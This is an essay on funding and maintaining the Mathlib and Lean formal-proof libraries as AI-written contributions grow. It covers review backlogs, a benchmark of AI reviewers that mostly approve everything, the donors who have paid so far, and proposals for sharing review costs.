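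On May 13, 2026, the review queue in Mathlib (2026) included a contribution about polygons labeled "LLM-generated", which had been in review for 78 days. Its author had used Claude Code for some of the proofs and edited the results. A contribution about tilings, which did not have that label, had been in review for 100 days. Another contribution listed Harmonic's AI prover Aristotle as a co-author but had no AI label, so counting labels would miss some AI-written work.

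AI reviewers could help if they were reliable. *MATHLIBPR* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) tested their reliability on 15,895 versions of past Mathlib contributions, all of which compiled. Mathlib had accepted 11,409 of these versions unchanged. Each of the other 4,486 was later revised by its author or never accepted. The models had to tell the two groups apart without seeing the reviewers' comments.

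The coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.4, judged 500 versions from each group. When given the most information, it approved 92 percent of the accepted versions but rejected only 12 percent of the others. Its average over the two groups was 52 percent, compared with the 50 percent it would have scored by approving everything. Small models did even worse. Qwen3-8B correctly rejected none, and a small DeepSeek model rejected 2.3 percent of the versions it should have.

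These results probably understate how well today's models review, since those models are stronger. Versions also counted as not ready if their authors later made only minor improvements, so even a good reviewer might have approved some of them. Still, an AI reviewer that approves nearly everything saves maintainers no time, because they have to check its approvals themselves.

Better AI reviews may also cost much more. Ilin reports a median estimated price of $0.20 for 285 earlier reviews by Lean Pool's review service and $89.03 for six later ones. Nobody independently checked the accuracy of either set, so we don't know whether the expensive reviews were better. But at $89, reviewing a small contribution could easily cost more than having an AI write it.

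### Why too few people pay

Anyone can use Mathlib for free, and one person's use doesn't limit anyone else's. Economists call this a public good, and people tend to underfund public goods because they can benefit without paying.

Suppose 20 teams each use a library for 1,000 proofs a year and save $22 per proof, as in the earlier break-even example. Upkeep costs $40,000 a year. Together the teams save $440,000 a year, so the upkeep is well worth paying for. But each team saves only $22,000, so none would pay for all of it, and each would prefer the others to pay.

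Every contribution to a library uses up some of its reviewers' time. A company that only cites Mathlib's lemmas takes almost none of the maintainers' time, but if it submits thousands of AI-written lemmas, everyone else may have to wait longer for review. The people who benefit from the library are therefore not always the ones who create its review work.

### Who has paid so far

Most of the known money for Lean and its libraries has come from donors.

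| Date | Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Charles Hoskinson | Carnegie Mellon University, for a centre focused on Lean | $20 million |
| 2023 | Simons Foundation International | Lean FRO | $5 million |
| December 2024 | XTX Markets, as founding donor | AI for Math Fund | $9 million at launch |
| July 2025 | Alex Gerko | Lean FRO | $5 million |
| July 2025 | Alex Gerko | Mathlib, for the new Mathlib Initiative | $5 million |
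| February 2026 | Harmonic | Lean FRO | Not announced in its timeline |
| July 2026 | Amazon | Lean FRO | Not announced in its timeline |

Lean FRO calls Amazon's gift the largest in its history, so it was presumably more than $5 million. Lean FRO was founded in July 2023 to run for five years. According to the Simons Foundation, Lean FRO will then disband and become a non-profit foundation, like those that support the Rust programming language and the Linux operating system. That foundation will need an income from about 2028.

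According to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko*, Lean FRO's half of Gerko's gifts is meant to make Lean easier to use and connect formal proofs with ordinary mathematical language. Mathlib's half is meant to cover more mathematics and add features. Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit, houses the resulting Mathlib Initiative, which launched in September 2025.

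The Mathlib Initiative has put reviewing first. Its plan for October 2025 to September 2026 included a paid editorial team of research mathematicians who would sort contributions, do initial reviews and pass them to the right experts. The Initiative aimed to answer 90 percent of review requests within a week by the end of that period. The long waits in the May 2026 queue suggest that it still had a lot to do four months before the deadline. But total waits don't show how quickly each request was answered, because a contribution can go through several rounds of review.

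The AI for Math Fund spends more on new projects than on upkeep. Renaissance Philanthropy launched it with XTX Markets and announced $18 million in grants in September 2025, twice the amount at launch. New projects may produce useful lemmas and tools, but they also give maintainers more to review and update.

The clearest example of government funding comes from Britain's research agency ARIA, which moved £18 million into open-source tools without settling who will maintain them after 2027.

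### Libraries that companies build

Axiom, Anthropic and OpenAI have shown that companies can afford to build libraries on a scale that Mathlib's volunteers can't match. But companies have less reason to maintain the code after they have proved the theorem they wanted. Mismatched versions caused the earlier problem with importing Axiom's two large libraries into Lean Eval. The code is public and its proofs are valid, but people can't use it alongside current work until somebody updates it.

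A company has a much stronger reason to maintain a library that its own products need. Amazon's proofs cover cryptographic code that it runs every day, so it benefits from keeping them up to date. Outsiders can reasonably expect such a library to last, though only in the areas the company cares about.

In *sloplib* (February 2026), Buzzard asked Mathlib's developers what would go wrong if AI wrote and maintained its own low-quality extension of Mathlib. Anne Baanen expected the huge files to need many powerful machines. Joseph Myers worried that excess length would multiply across layers, so a library with three layers, each ten times longer than necessary, would be 1,000 times too long. Bryan Wang thought such a library was more likely to fail because companies would each keep a private copy instead of cooperating, especially when a famous open problem seemed within reach.

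Private copies would be wasteful because each company would pay to repair the same lemmas after every upgrade. Tau Ceti, which launched five months later, is partly an answer to this problem. It gives companies a shared place for foundational material and still lets them announce their research results as separate projects.

### Ways to pay for upkeep

Contributors to Tau Ceti currently pay for the AI that writes their code, and the project covers initial checks and reviews for individuals, although it has hardly any budget for this. Its developers plan to have large contributors later cover the cost of AI reviews by donating money or computing credits, or by running the reviews on their own models. These shared resources could then also provide free reviews for individuals.

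This plan is fair in one important respect, because the organizations that cause most of the review costs would pay them. It would also discourage companies from submitting code they don't think is worth reviewing. But it charges people who add to the library and not people who only use it. A company could avoid paying by keeping its improvements private, which would make the library less complete.

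If a company pays in kind by running reviews on its own model, that model may review code it wrote and could easily miss its own mistakes. Tau Ceti could reduce this risk by having a different company's model review each contribution.

Donors can start projects quickly. Gerko's gift was announced in July 2025, and the Mathlib Initiative launched that September. Donors can also pay for unglamorous work without needing a return. However, three of the seven gifts in the table came from Gerko or his company, so one donor changing his mind could do a lot of damage. Donations also tend to have an end date, while a library needs repairs for as long as people use it.

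Public funding makes economic sense because the benefits are spread across universities, companies and countries. Governments could also fund people who can't afford to pay for AI, a barrier that Tau Ceti's developers acknowledge but don't know how to remove. But research programmes usually reward new results and can change direction, as ARIA's did. A government that wanted to support a library would do better to fund it like a public archive, with a modest budget that continues from year to year.

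Any of these sources could pay maintainers. If a maintainer costs $200,000 a year, the Mathlib Initiative's $5 million would pay five people for five years, a substantial addition to 28 maintainers who mostly have other jobs. Lean FRO already planned in its second year to assign employees to Mathlib's technical debt and review process. But money can't immediately create more experts. A good maintainer needs years of experience with both Lean and a branch of mathematics, so some of the money should go towards training new reviewers.

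The most promising arrangement is to charge large contributors for AI reviews and computing, and to use long-term public or charitable funding for human maintainers. Review and computing costs rise with the amount of code companies submit, so the companies should bear them. Maintainers have to be paid even in a year without submissions, because Lean will still change and somebody will have to decide what the library's definitions should mean.
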